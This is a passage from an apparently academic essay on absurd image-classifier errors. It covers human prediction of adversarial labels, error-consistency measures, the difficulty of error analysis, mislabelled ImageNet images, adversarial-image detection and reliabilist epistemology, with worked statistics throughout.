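The other experiments used four more sets of pictures:

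- eight patterns that look like television static
- handwritten digits altered so that a network misread them
- photographs with a patch of noise in one corner
- computer models of objects with adversarial surfaces, made with the method behind the turtle labelled "rifle"

In every experiment, 81 to 98 per cent of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify pictures.

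### How strong is the agreement?

A participant can match the network more often than chance predicts and still disagree with it on nearly every pattern. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 patterns will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, about 45 per cent of random guessers would count as agreeing. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on 24 or more patterns.

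The table compares the shares that Zhou and Firestone reported with the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
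| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns ("What is this?") | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with adversarial surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

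The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* counted participants as agreeing with the network only if luck could not easily explain their scores. This lowered the share who agreed from 91 to 31.3 per cent in the experiment with first and second choices, and from 81 to 8.4 per cent for the static pictures. The test is harsh when there are few trials, since a participant who matched three of the eight static pictures, three times as many as expected by chance, would still fail it. The averages over all participants still show some agreement.

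The post's objections to two other experiments are more damaging. In the digit task, participants mostly answered "8", whatever the network had answered. In the photographs, the noise in the corner often contained a tiny picture of the thing the network named, such as a fish. Anyone who spots the fish can guess the label, so correct guesses here are weak evidence that people can foresee errors with a subtle trigger.

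Agreement also varied greatly between patterns. People often chose the network's label for a few patterns, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. When they could choose from all 48 labels, they did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to test how much the foils mattered. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, so guessing would match the network's label 25 per cent of the time. Participants chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the foils were random, but only 28.5 per cent when the foils shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern contained a bright orange curve, and the network had labelled it "volcano". The foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have such a curve.

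Dujmović and colleagues picked these foils by their own judgement, to make the task hard, but the harder test is more relevant here. The network labelled the image "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence, out of 1,000 labels that included the three foils, so someone who wanted to foresee that answer would have to rule out the lighter and the missile too.

Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like pictures that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, then asked participants which of three pictures best matched a given label. Even with easy options, participants performed at chance overall and did not beat chance on any single picture.

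Another experiment used 20 patterns that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. People again preferred the network's label to random alternative labels, but not to alternatives with similar features. With the similar alternatives, two randomly chosen networks would give the same label more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for a network and a person.

People can therefore often recognise the network's label among poor alternatives, but much less often among good ones. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could easily name the label without some idea of the options. In the closest test of this, people chose from 48 labels and matched the network about 10 per cent of the time. They did somewhat better as a group. For 63 per cent of the patterns, the network's label was among their five most popular answers, compared with about 10 per cent expected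 by chance. A crowd might therefore produce a useful shortlist, at least when choosing from 48 labels rather than the full 1,000.

Most of these pictures also differ from the errors that Rathkopf and Heinrichs have in mind, because an abstract pattern has no correct label and plainly looks odd. The objects with adversarial surfaces are a better match, since anyone can recognise a turtle or a baseball and the network's label is often absurd. People preferred the network's label for these objects to a random alternative 59.6 per cent of the time. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, because the changes are too fine for the eye and often too small for a monitor to display.

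People who agree with a network's label are not necessarily making the same mistake. Zhou and Firestone observe that a person can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, a distinction a classifier cannot make when it is forced to choose a label.

### Alterations that sway people

Faint alterations can influence people who do not see how the network's label relates to the picture. To test whether the alterations in their brief-viewing experiment simply made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues included a control in which they turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. This left it with almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human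 and machine perception*, and report a difference in error rates of 4 to 9 percentage points.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested pictures for which both options were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. More than half the time, people chose the label that the alteration favoured.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller alterations. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, such as a vase altered towards "cat" and the same vase altered towards "truck", and decided which was more cat-like. The faintest alterations changed each colour value by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, and the strongest by at most 16. With the faintest alterations, people picked the version altered towards the category they were asked about 52 per cent of the time, while a network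 not used to make the alterations did so 85.3 per cent of the time. Across all strengths in three such experiments, people's choices were roughly 3 to 7 percentage points above chance.

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of these results, reports that participants typically said their choices felt arbitrary. People and networks seem to share some sensitivity to these alterations, but people who feel they are guessing cannot warn anyone that a network will label the vase "cat". In this experiment, the question had also already mentioned the cat.

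### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

None of these experiments asked people to pick out the ordinary photographs that a network would get wrong. But other evidence bears indirectly on whether people could do this by noticing which photographs they find hard themselves. If people and networks failed on the same pictures, a person's hesitation would help predict a network's errors.

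Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with a number they call error consistency. For each picture, two observers agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by luck alone, so the measure corrects for this. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

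With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed agreement, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two observers are each right on 90 of 100 pictures. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 86 pictures, they share three errors, compared with one expected by chance. Then $\kappa$ is 0.04 divided by 0.18, or about 0.22. It would be 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they failed on the same ten pictures.

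Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks. On pictures like the cat with elephant skin, the average consistency was 0.33 between two people and 0.62 between two networks. It was only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.08 between a person and AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings. They were less consistent with people on ordinary ImageNet photographs, although that comparison involved only two people, who made few errors.

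How hard a person found a picture was therefore a poor guide to whether these networks would fail on it. Some later networks may make errors more like people's. Veerabadran and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision transformers' errors matched human errors better than convolutional networks' did. They also note that people and machines still make systematically different errors, even as machines get better at handling distorted pictures.

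Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer gave. If one observer labels a cube "box" and the other labels it "hippopotamus", they count as agreeing, because both are wrong. To compare the labels, researchers can draw up a confusion matrix for each observer, a table of how often each kind of object receives each label. One way to compare two such tables is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one kind of object, let $P_k$ be the share of people's errors that go to label $k$, and $Q_k$ the network's share. The divergence is

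$$D = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

If people who mislabel cubes answer "box" 90 per cent of the time and "hippopotamus" 10 per cent, while a network splits its errors equally between the two labels, $D$ is about 0.37. It would be 0 if the network's shares matched people's.

Geirhos and colleagues object that such comparisons pool many pictures, so they do not show whether two observers failed on the same ones. Researchers can instead take the pictures that both observers got wrong and count how often the two gave the same wrong label. Alcorn and colleagues did something similar for rotated objects, but they compared networks only with each other. Dujmović and colleagues got their figure of about 10 per cent by comparing people's labels with networks' labels picture by picture, but they used abstract patterns that have no correct label.

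### Learning a network's habits

People can predict a label from what they have learned about how networks behave, as well as from their own difficulty with a picture. Someone who knows that standard networks favour texture over shape can predict that a cat with elephant skin will probably get the label "elephant". They can do this without a list of options and without doubting that the animal is a cat. Likewise, once Shane had seen Microsoft's service report sheep on a few empty green hillsides, she could reasonably expect the same answer for the next one. In both cases a person can foresee both the failure and the label, contrary to Rathkopf and Heinrichs's claim.

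An engineer could also use one network to flag pictures that another is likely to get wrong, but this wouldn't show whether the error will be mild or absurd. Networks had much higher error consistency with each other than with people. The odd poses that Alcorn and colleagues tested usually fooled several networks, though the networks mostly gave different wrong labels.

The claim that people cannot foresee the label is therefore too strong for errors that follow from a network's known tendencies. It is more plausible for isolated errors on clear photographs, such as the dragonfly labelled "skunk", where no known tendency would have suggested the label beforehand.

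## Why do they make error analysis hard?

Engineers improve a classifier by studying its mistakes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Tabulate the confusions by counting how often each kind of object received each wrong label.
3. Sort the errors by cause, such as fog, an odd pose or two breeds that look alike.
4. Fix the most important causes, usually by adding suitable training images.
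5. Test the new version on fresh images.

Error analysis works well for common errors. If a classifier labels 40 out of 1,000 foggy photographs of buses as trucks, that error has a high count in the confusion matrix, and anyone who looks at the photographs can see the fog. Adding foggy buses to the training images will probably help.

Absurd errors are hard to analyse because they are rare and their causes can be unclear. If a classifier labels a cube "hippopotamus" once in 10,000 pictures, the test images may not include an example. If they do, it adds one count to a nearly empty table of confusions, because a classifier with 1,000 labels can make 999,000 different ones. One count does not show whether the classifier often confuses the two classes. It also does not show what to fix, since the cause could be the cube, the lighting or a pattern that nobody can see. Adding more cubes to the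 training data may not help with the next absurd error, just as training AlexNet on odd poses of some objects did little for the objects left out.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose a classifier makes no radical errors on $n$ test images. If its true rate of radical errors is $p$ and the images are independent, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

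$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for harmful output, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table applies the rule to a service that labels a million images a day.

| Test images without a radical error | Upper bound on the rate | Radical errors a day at that rate |
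|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 60 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

If labelling an image takes ten seconds, 300,000 images take more than 800 hours.

The true rate may be far below the bound, but finding no such errors in a test doesn't justify reporting a rate of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine and engineering, where researchers have long advised reporting an upper bound on the rate of complications that have not yet occurred.

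The rarity of radical errors also makes it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose the old version of a classifier made one radical error in 10,000 images and the new version makes none in another 10,000. Even if the true rate were still 1 in 10,000, the new version would have a 37 per cent chance of making no radical errors in that test.

Testing many versions and keeping one that made no errors weakens the result further, because with enough versions one will pass by luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of rules for deciding which of a classifier's answers to accept, corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent risk of a false guarantee by 315. Showing that an error rate is below 5 per cent then takes 171 images without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen in advance.

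The bound holds only if the test images are an independent random sample of the images the classifier will receive in use. Ten thousand frames from one video of a cube are almost copies of a single picture, so they provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent images. A new camera, season or group of customers can also change the images, and *ShiftGuard* gives no guarantee under arbitrary changes of this kind. Microsoft's service could have passed a large test that included few hillsides and still reported sheep in nearly every hiker's photographs.

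The bound limits how often a random image causes a radical error, but an attacker searches for one that will. Even if the classifier fails on only one image in a billion, an attacker who can find or make that image can submit it every time.

### Invisible causes and unknown answers

To sort errors by cause, an analyst has to notice what the failing pictures have in common. If 12 of 20 absurd errors involve fog, the pattern is easy to see. A visible but seemingly irrelevant trigger, such as the snow behind the huskies, may also become obvious when the analyst compares enough failures. But looking at more pictures does not help if the trigger is a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. The analyst may then blame something visible that had nothing to do with the error.

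Programs such as Domino and FACTS group errors by the network's internal numbers instead of by what people see. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) notes that these groups are often hard to interpret, because they correspond to regions in the network's internal space rather than to concepts people understand. Engineers could still search a large collection for more images in the same region, but they could not tell a photographer what to photograph.

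These steps also need the correct label for every image, which is usually missing once the classifier is in use. The user of a phone app will notice if it labels a mushroom "nail", but if a medical system labels a brain tumour "meningitis", the error may go unnoticed because the answer is plausible. According to an article from the publisher O'Reilly, when a person consults a machine before deciding on a patient's treatment, nobody may ever find out whether the machine was right.

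User complaints are a biased sample of errors, with many mushrooms labelled "nail" but few tumours labelled "meningitis". Engineers can instead have experts label a random sample of images from actual use, but if radical errors occur once in 10,000 images, the experts will have to label 10,000 on average to find one.

### Faulty labels

Some apparent absurdities are mistakes by the people who labelled the test images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports what trained annotators found when they relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Another 3.8 per cent of the images show nothing that has an ImageNet label, and 33.3 per cent show things from more than one class. A correct answer can look absurd when the label names something else in the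 image, as "barn" did for the picture labelled "ox".

Estimates of the share of wrong labels depend on who relabels the images and how. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gets 11.1 per cent from the same new annotations, after leaving out images that an annotator was unsure about, and 15.7 per cent from an older relabelling. The two relabellings agree for only 86 per cent of the images on whether the original label was right. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the 1,000 classes, found that about 40 per cent of the images have several labels and about 5 per cent have no correct ImageNet label.

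A strong classifier probably makes only a few absurd errors per thousand clear photographs, so correct answers that look absurd because of faulty labels could easily outnumber them. If 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, and one wrong label in 20 made a correct answer look absurd, there would be about six such cases per thousand images.

Concentrating on the hardest images makes this worse. Guo examined the 1,892 validation images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Among those for which the new annotations gave a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong original label. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 per cent had a correct label and a single labelled object that none of the classifiers named.

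A wrong label makes every classifier that answers correctly look wrong. By Guo's figures, about one in five mislabelled images were counted as errors for all 66 classifiers, compared with about one in 60 correctly labelled images. An analyst who finds an image that every classifier seems to get wrong should therefore check the label first.

ImageNet-A seems to have more reliable labels, although it was also built from images that networks got wrong. In Guo's study, one person judged 200 of its images without seeing any network's answers. The label was wrong for 10 per cent of the 140 images that this person could decide on, which is no worse than in ImageNet as a whole. The final selection by hand probably removed many faulty labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the networks' errors on ImageNet-A are real.

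Faulty labels can also hide errors, because the test counts a network's wrong answer as correct if the annotator made the same mistake. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, another collection of difficult images, and accepted only labels for things that the new annotators had found in the picture. The model's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, but 26 per cent of the answers first marked wrong turned out to be correct, and 13 per cent of those first marked correct turned out to be wrong. Correcting labels can therefore change which errors an analyst would study even when it hardly changes accuracy.

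Volkov and colleagues think people and AI models label images best when they work together. They cite a case study in which annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with them. The annotators adopted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time.

### Accident or attack?

Once an analyst has confirmed that an absurd label is wrong, the remedy depends on whether someone caused the error deliberately. Engineers may need different training images or a better camera to fix an accidental error, but after an attack they may need to find out who had access to the images and block that person. The label is weak evidence of whether there was an attack, since attacks and accidents can both produce absurd or mild errors.

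If the original image still exists, for example on the camera's memory card, the analyst can compare it with the image the classifier received. Many tiny differences that together change the label suggest tampering, since the effects of random changes of that size mostly cancel out. Compression and resizing also alter many pixel values, so the analyst should apply the same processing to the original and check whether the error appears. If the two images are identical, nobody altered the file in between, but somebody may still have put a patch next to the object or chosen the scene to fool the classifier.

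New photographs of the same object help show whether the cause is in the scene or only in one file. The printed turtle was labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints, whereas altering a file has no effect on new photographs. But accidental errors can also persist, as with huskies in the snow, or disappear when the camera moves slightly. The analyst can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If an ordinary turtle in the same place is labelled "turtle", the cause is probably the first turtle's surface.

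Statistical detectors look for signs that an image is adversarial. Some measure how uncertain the network is. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, run the same network many times with different random parts switched off, and compare two measures. The first is entropy, which is high when the average probabilities are spread over several labels:

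$$H = -\sum_i \bar p_i \ln \bar p_i$$

Here $\bar p_i$ is the average probability of label $i$ over all the runs. The other measure is mutual information, which is this entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs. It is high when the runs' predictions contradict each other.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. If every run gives each label a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If half the runs give "1" a probability of 1 and the other half give "7" a probability of 1, both measures are 0.69. A detector that uses entropy would therefore raise a false alarm for an ambiguous but ordinary digit, while one that uses mutual information would not. But Smith and Gal found that some measures do not distinguish adversarial images from unusual images that nobody attacked.

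Other detectors check whether an image's label is fragile. Fragility can be a sign of an attack, since some adversarial examples lose their effect after a slight rotation, but ordinary errors can be fragile too. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) found that confident errors on unaltered images were especially common among images whose label changed unusually easily.

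Newer detectors combine several signs that an image is adversarial. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) measures how well an image matches many general descriptions and how those matches change when the image is altered slightly. It did well on the kinds of attack it was trained on and also worked on others.

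However, attackers who know how a detector works can often get past it, even when it seems reliable in ordinary tests (*GraphRectify*, 2026). *KoALA* (2025) says that most detectors have no formal guarantee against such attackers.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to close this gap by training a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. With the threshold set to reject about 5 per cent of ordinary images, informed attackers still got past the verifier in about 51 to 58 per cent of attacks that limited the change to each colour value, though older detectors did much worse against these attacks. When attacks instead limited the overall size of the change, they succeeded about 95 per cent of the time on two image collections and 38 per cent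 on a third.

We can learn little from these results about how to interpret an alarm. At a million images a day, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 50,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of attacks. An analyst who has already confirmed an error needs to know how often the detector raises an alarm for accidental errors. The false-alarm rate on ordinary images doesn't measure this, because the classifier labels most of those images correctly. A verifier will probably reject many accidental errors as well as attacks, since it checks whether another network supports the label.

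If the original image, new photographs and detectors do not show whether an error was accidental or adversarial, it makes sense to record the cause as undetermined and guard against both possibilities. The analyst can also report the rate of accidental errors as a range. For example, if a test of 10,000 images contains two accidental errors and three undetermined ones, the observed rate is between 2 and 5 in 10,000.

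### Searching for confident errors

Several methods are designed to find errors that a random test would miss. In some, people label only the images most likely to reveal a mistake. Checking the classifier's least confident answers is an easy way to find errors, but it misses the confident ones. In 2015, Attenberg and colleagues proposed paying people for every confident mistake they could find. Later programs by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Bansal and Weld divided the images into clusters and searched for those with many errors.

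Bennette and colleagues object that such searches may find errors simply by chance. If a classifier's confidence is accurate, 20 per cent of its answers with 80 per cent confidence should be wrong. They therefore compare the number of errors found with the number that the confidence values predict:

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_q (1 - \hat p_q)}$$

SDR stands for standardized discovery ratio, and $\hat p_q$ is the classifier's confidence for image $q$. Suppose someone checks 50 images, each with a confidence of 0.9. We would expect about five errors, so finding ten gives an SDR of 2.

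Their own search has three steps:

1. For each unlabelled image, a program looks for the smallest change that gives it a different label. It only needs the classifier's answers, not its weights.
2. It compares the size of this change with the typical size for images with similar confidence.
3. A person labels the images that needed an unusually small change.

The idea behind the search is that a confident answer that is easy to change may depend on patterns irrelevant to the task. Bennette and colleagues tested the search on three classifiers with deliberate weaknesses. One was trained to tell cats from dogs on images that included no black cats. They repeated each search 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images. For the cat-and-dog classifier, their search had found about four times as many errors after 20 images as expected from the confidence values, and still more than twice as many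 after 50. The other searches found about as many as expected. On all three classifiers, the new search had the highest ratio of found to expected errors.

This search ranks each image separately, so it can find an isolated error. In the cat and dog test, however, the first errors it found mostly had a visible pattern, with the classifier labelling dogs as "cat" when they had light fur or were on a light background. The test had only two labels, so none of these errors was radical. It is unclear whether the search works as well for absurd errors. Even if it also quadrupled the rate at which people found those, they would still have to label about 2,500 images to find an error that occurs once in 10,000.

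People can also search a labelled test set for images where classifiers give the official label a very low probability. Guo ranked ImageNet's images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave the official label. Among the lowest-ranked images, 58 per cent of the labels were wrong. The ranking is therefore useful for correcting a test set, but anyone looking for absurd errors would first have to remove the wrongly labelled images.

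### Finding groups and generating images

Other tools look for error slices, which are groups of images that a classifier often gets wrong. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a study of medical images, looks for attributes associated with a much higher error rate. For example, a classifier might misclassify 20 per cent of X-rays taken from the side but only 4 per cent of the rest. The method also uses patients' reports and other records, so it might find a pattern that people cannot see in the images if something in the records correlates with it.

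*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups misclassified images by concepts that people can name, which makes the groups easier to interpret than those of Domino and FACTS. It favours small, uniform groups over large, mixed ones because engineers can diagnose and fix the errors in them more easily. Zhang et al. extend the approach to programs that locate individual objects in a picture.

These methods look for groups of failures, so they are of little use for a single error, such as one cube labelled "hippopotamus". They are also limited to the images in the test set. *FailureAtlas* (2025) adds that such a set may cover some conditions poorly and make it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. Its method tries new combinations of concepts instead, but it tests image generators rather than classifiers.

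Engineers can do something similar for a classifier by generating test images. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models, a common type of image generator, to test three ImageNet classifiers and to create driving scenes. Generated images can reveal a single error, and engineers can then vary the background, pose or lighting to see whether it is part of a pattern.

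| Tool | Finds isolated errors? | Finds patterns? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for confident errors | Yes | Only if a person notices what the errors have in common | People must label every candidate |
| Group-finding methods | No | Yes | The test set must contain several similar failures |
| Generated test images | Yes | Yes, if engineers vary one thing at a time | The images may differ from those in real use |

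Generated images also need correct labels. A generator asked for a cube may produce something that looks more like a box, and a classifier that labels it a box would then be correct, even though its label differs from the description. Even when the labels are correct, the error rate on generated images, like the one on ImageNet-A, does not show how often a classifier will fail in use.

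## Does one absurd error show that an accurate classifier is unreliable?

Once engineers have confirmed an absurd error, they must decide whether to keep trusting the classifier's other answers. According to reliabilism, a leading theory of justified belief, they may do so as long as the classifier is right often enough. Humphreys thought a single egregious error could be a reason to stop trusting it.

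### Reliabilism

Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) set out the best-known version of the theory, in which a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman observed that the methods we distrust for forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while eyesight, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

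The process does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also need not be able to explain why the process works. This makes the theory attractive for neural networks, whose calculations are far too long for anyone to check.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, they want researchers to have reasons to think a method is reliable. These reasons can come from tests of the program and its results, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the approach to algorithms in general.

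Under reliabilism, people can reject a label they can see is absurd. Goldman added that a belief is not justified if the person could and should have used another reliable process that would have stopped them from believing it. Someone who has seen the picture of the cube is therefore not justified in believing the label "hippopotamus", however accurate the classifier is. The dispute is about labels that the user cannot check, such as "meningitis" for a patient with an undiscovered brain tumour.

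### Humphreys's challenge

Humphreys accepted that a source of knowledge must be right most of the time. According to Durán, Humphreys argued that we must also consider how severe its errors are, because a serious enough error can undermine the belief that someone "truly knows what they are talking about".

Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software reused parts from Ariane 4 that had worked properly there. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself because the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a number format that was too small. Launching a second Ariane 5 with the same code would have been reckless, even though one failure hardly changes the software's success rate. The failure showed that the software's success on Ariane 4 did not make it reliable on Ariane 5, which flew differently.

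An absurd label could also be evidence that a classifier's record depends on something other than the ability we thought it had. Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that a classifier recognises cubes by their shape, and think there is a 5 per cent chance that it uses a shortcut that happened to work in testing. Suppose also that it calls a cube "hippopotamus" once in a million pictures if it uses shape, and once in a thousand if it uses the shortcut. If we see this error on a picture, the probability that it uses shape falls from 95 to about 2 per cent. An ordinary error that is equally likely in both cases, such as "box", would leave the probability at 95 per cent.

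This may be why Roger's answer is so alarming. People who know what a cube is almost never call it a hippopotamus. But the calculation assumes that good classifiers almost never make such errors either, and even strong networks probably make a few per thousand clear photographs. If a classifier that uses shape made the error as often as one that uses a shortcut, seeing it would not help us tell which kind of classifier we had.

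### The oncologist and the model

Rathkopf and Heinrichs develop the challenge with a medical example. An oncologist considers a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy, but an AI model classifies her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the model in 990. A reliabilist who considers only these records must say that the model's answer is better justified.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs disagree, because the records leave out what the errors are like. They argue that we can usually ignore this for human experts, since we make similar mistakes and know roughly what to expect, but that a model's mistakes may be nothing like ours. They conclude that no accuracy figure can fully measure how well justified a model's answers are.

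The example does not suit the argument very well. The patient is either eligible or not, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong. If the oncologist and the model disagree and their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.95} \approx 0.84$$

Without further information about this patient, the simple reliabilist answer seems correct.

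The argument is stronger if the oncologist and the model both have to choose among hundreds of diagnoses. Suppose all 50 of the oncologist's errors are near misses, while the model makes nine near misses and one absurd error. If a near miss counts as 1 unit of harm and an absurd error as 100, the oncologist's total is 50 and the model's is 109.

| | Correct | Ordinary errors | Absurd errors | Total cost |
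|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologist | 950 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Model | 990 | 9 | 1 | 109 |

The model is more accurate, but its errors do more than twice as much harm. The ranking reverses whenever an absurd error does more than 41 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose between them, but the total harm can still be expressed as a number. Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe a similar approach in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, in which the harm caused by errors in a field determines how much accuracy a model may lose between training and use.

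The severity of errors matters to what we should believe as well as to what we should do, because people often rely on something weaker than the exact answer. A doctor may choose a treatment that works for several similar diseases, and then needs to believe only that the diagnosis is right or nearly right. In this example, that belief is true in all 1,000 of the oncologist's cases and in 999 of the model's. The oncologist is therefore the more reliable source for the weaker belief, although the model is more reliable for the exact diagnosis. A reliabilist could object that the harm errors cause affects only what we should do, since the model's diagnosis is still more likely to be correct. But both sources are still being judged by how often a belief is true, so reliabilism can allow for severity without a new theory.

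### When nobody knows the costs

Rathkopf and Heinrichs could reply that these calculations assume we already know what the absurd errors are and how often they occur. Suppose instead that the model made ten ordinary errors and no absurd ones in 1,000 test cases. By the rule of three, its true rate of absurd errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If we count the harm of an ordinary error as 1 and that of an absurd error as at most 100, the expected harm per 1,000 cases is between 10 and 310, ignoring uncertainty about the rate of ordinary errors. The oncologist's 50 lies within this range, so the test does not show whether the model or the oncologist is better.

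A larger test can settle the matter. If the model makes no absurd errors in 30,000 cases, the upper bound falls to 1 in 10,000. Absurd errors could then add at most 10 per 1,000 cases, for a total of 20, well below the oncologist's 50. This works without predicting which absurd errors will occur, as long as the harm from each one is limited and the test cases resemble those in actual use.

A hospital may be able to set an upper limit on the harm an error could do, since it knows the label set and what its doctors do with each diagnosis. This is harder for a company that sells a general image recognition service, because its customers may use the labels in ways it doesn't know about. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's argument therefore rules out ranking classifiers only by their number of errors, but it rules out quantification altogether only when nobody can set such a limit or obtain representative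 test cases.

### Bad luck or a systematic fault?

Durán agrees that Humphreys found a real problem, but argues that we do not always have to stop considering an algorithm reliable after an egregious error. He proposes four conditions for deciding when we can keep, suspend or revise that judgement.

The first condition excludes errors caused by bad luck, such as a one-off miscalculation. To check for this, Durán suggests running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If it makes the same egregious error again, the fault is probably systematic.

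Whether an image classifier's error counts as systematic depends on what "similar conditions" means. A network with fixed weights does the same arithmetic each time it receives the same picture, so it gives the same label, apart from hardware faults and tiny rounding differences. If "similar conditions" means the same picture, every absurd error looks systematic, and Durán's condition excuses little more than computer glitches. Durán also requires the runs to be independent, and two runs of a fixed network on the same picture are not independent.

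If "similar conditions" includes slightly different pictures, many absurd errors may look like bad luck. The label "guacamole" disappeared when labsix rotated its altered picture of a cat, and Alcorn and colleagues found that a shift of 2 pixels could change whether a label was correct. But a correct label on the next video frame does not make an error harmless. The network will repeat the error whenever it receives the same frame again, and it may mislabel other objects in some frames too.

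Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman noted that the process behind a belief can be described so narrowly that it occurs only once, which makes it either completely reliable or completely unreliable. A network that labels 99 per cent of pictures correctly might still be wrong every time if the process is described as "this network labelling this picture". Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes to identify a mental process by its complete algorithm and all the variables that affect how it runs. For a classifier, that would presumably mean the trained network and its settings, but we would still have to choose which pictures to test it on.

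Buijsman addresses that choice, using machine learning as his test case. According to Grote and colleagues' summary, he argues that an output needs to be reliable only across a local range of similar circumstances, but the range must be wide enough to show that the output is not right by accident. Testing a single picture repeatedly is therefore not enough, and someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

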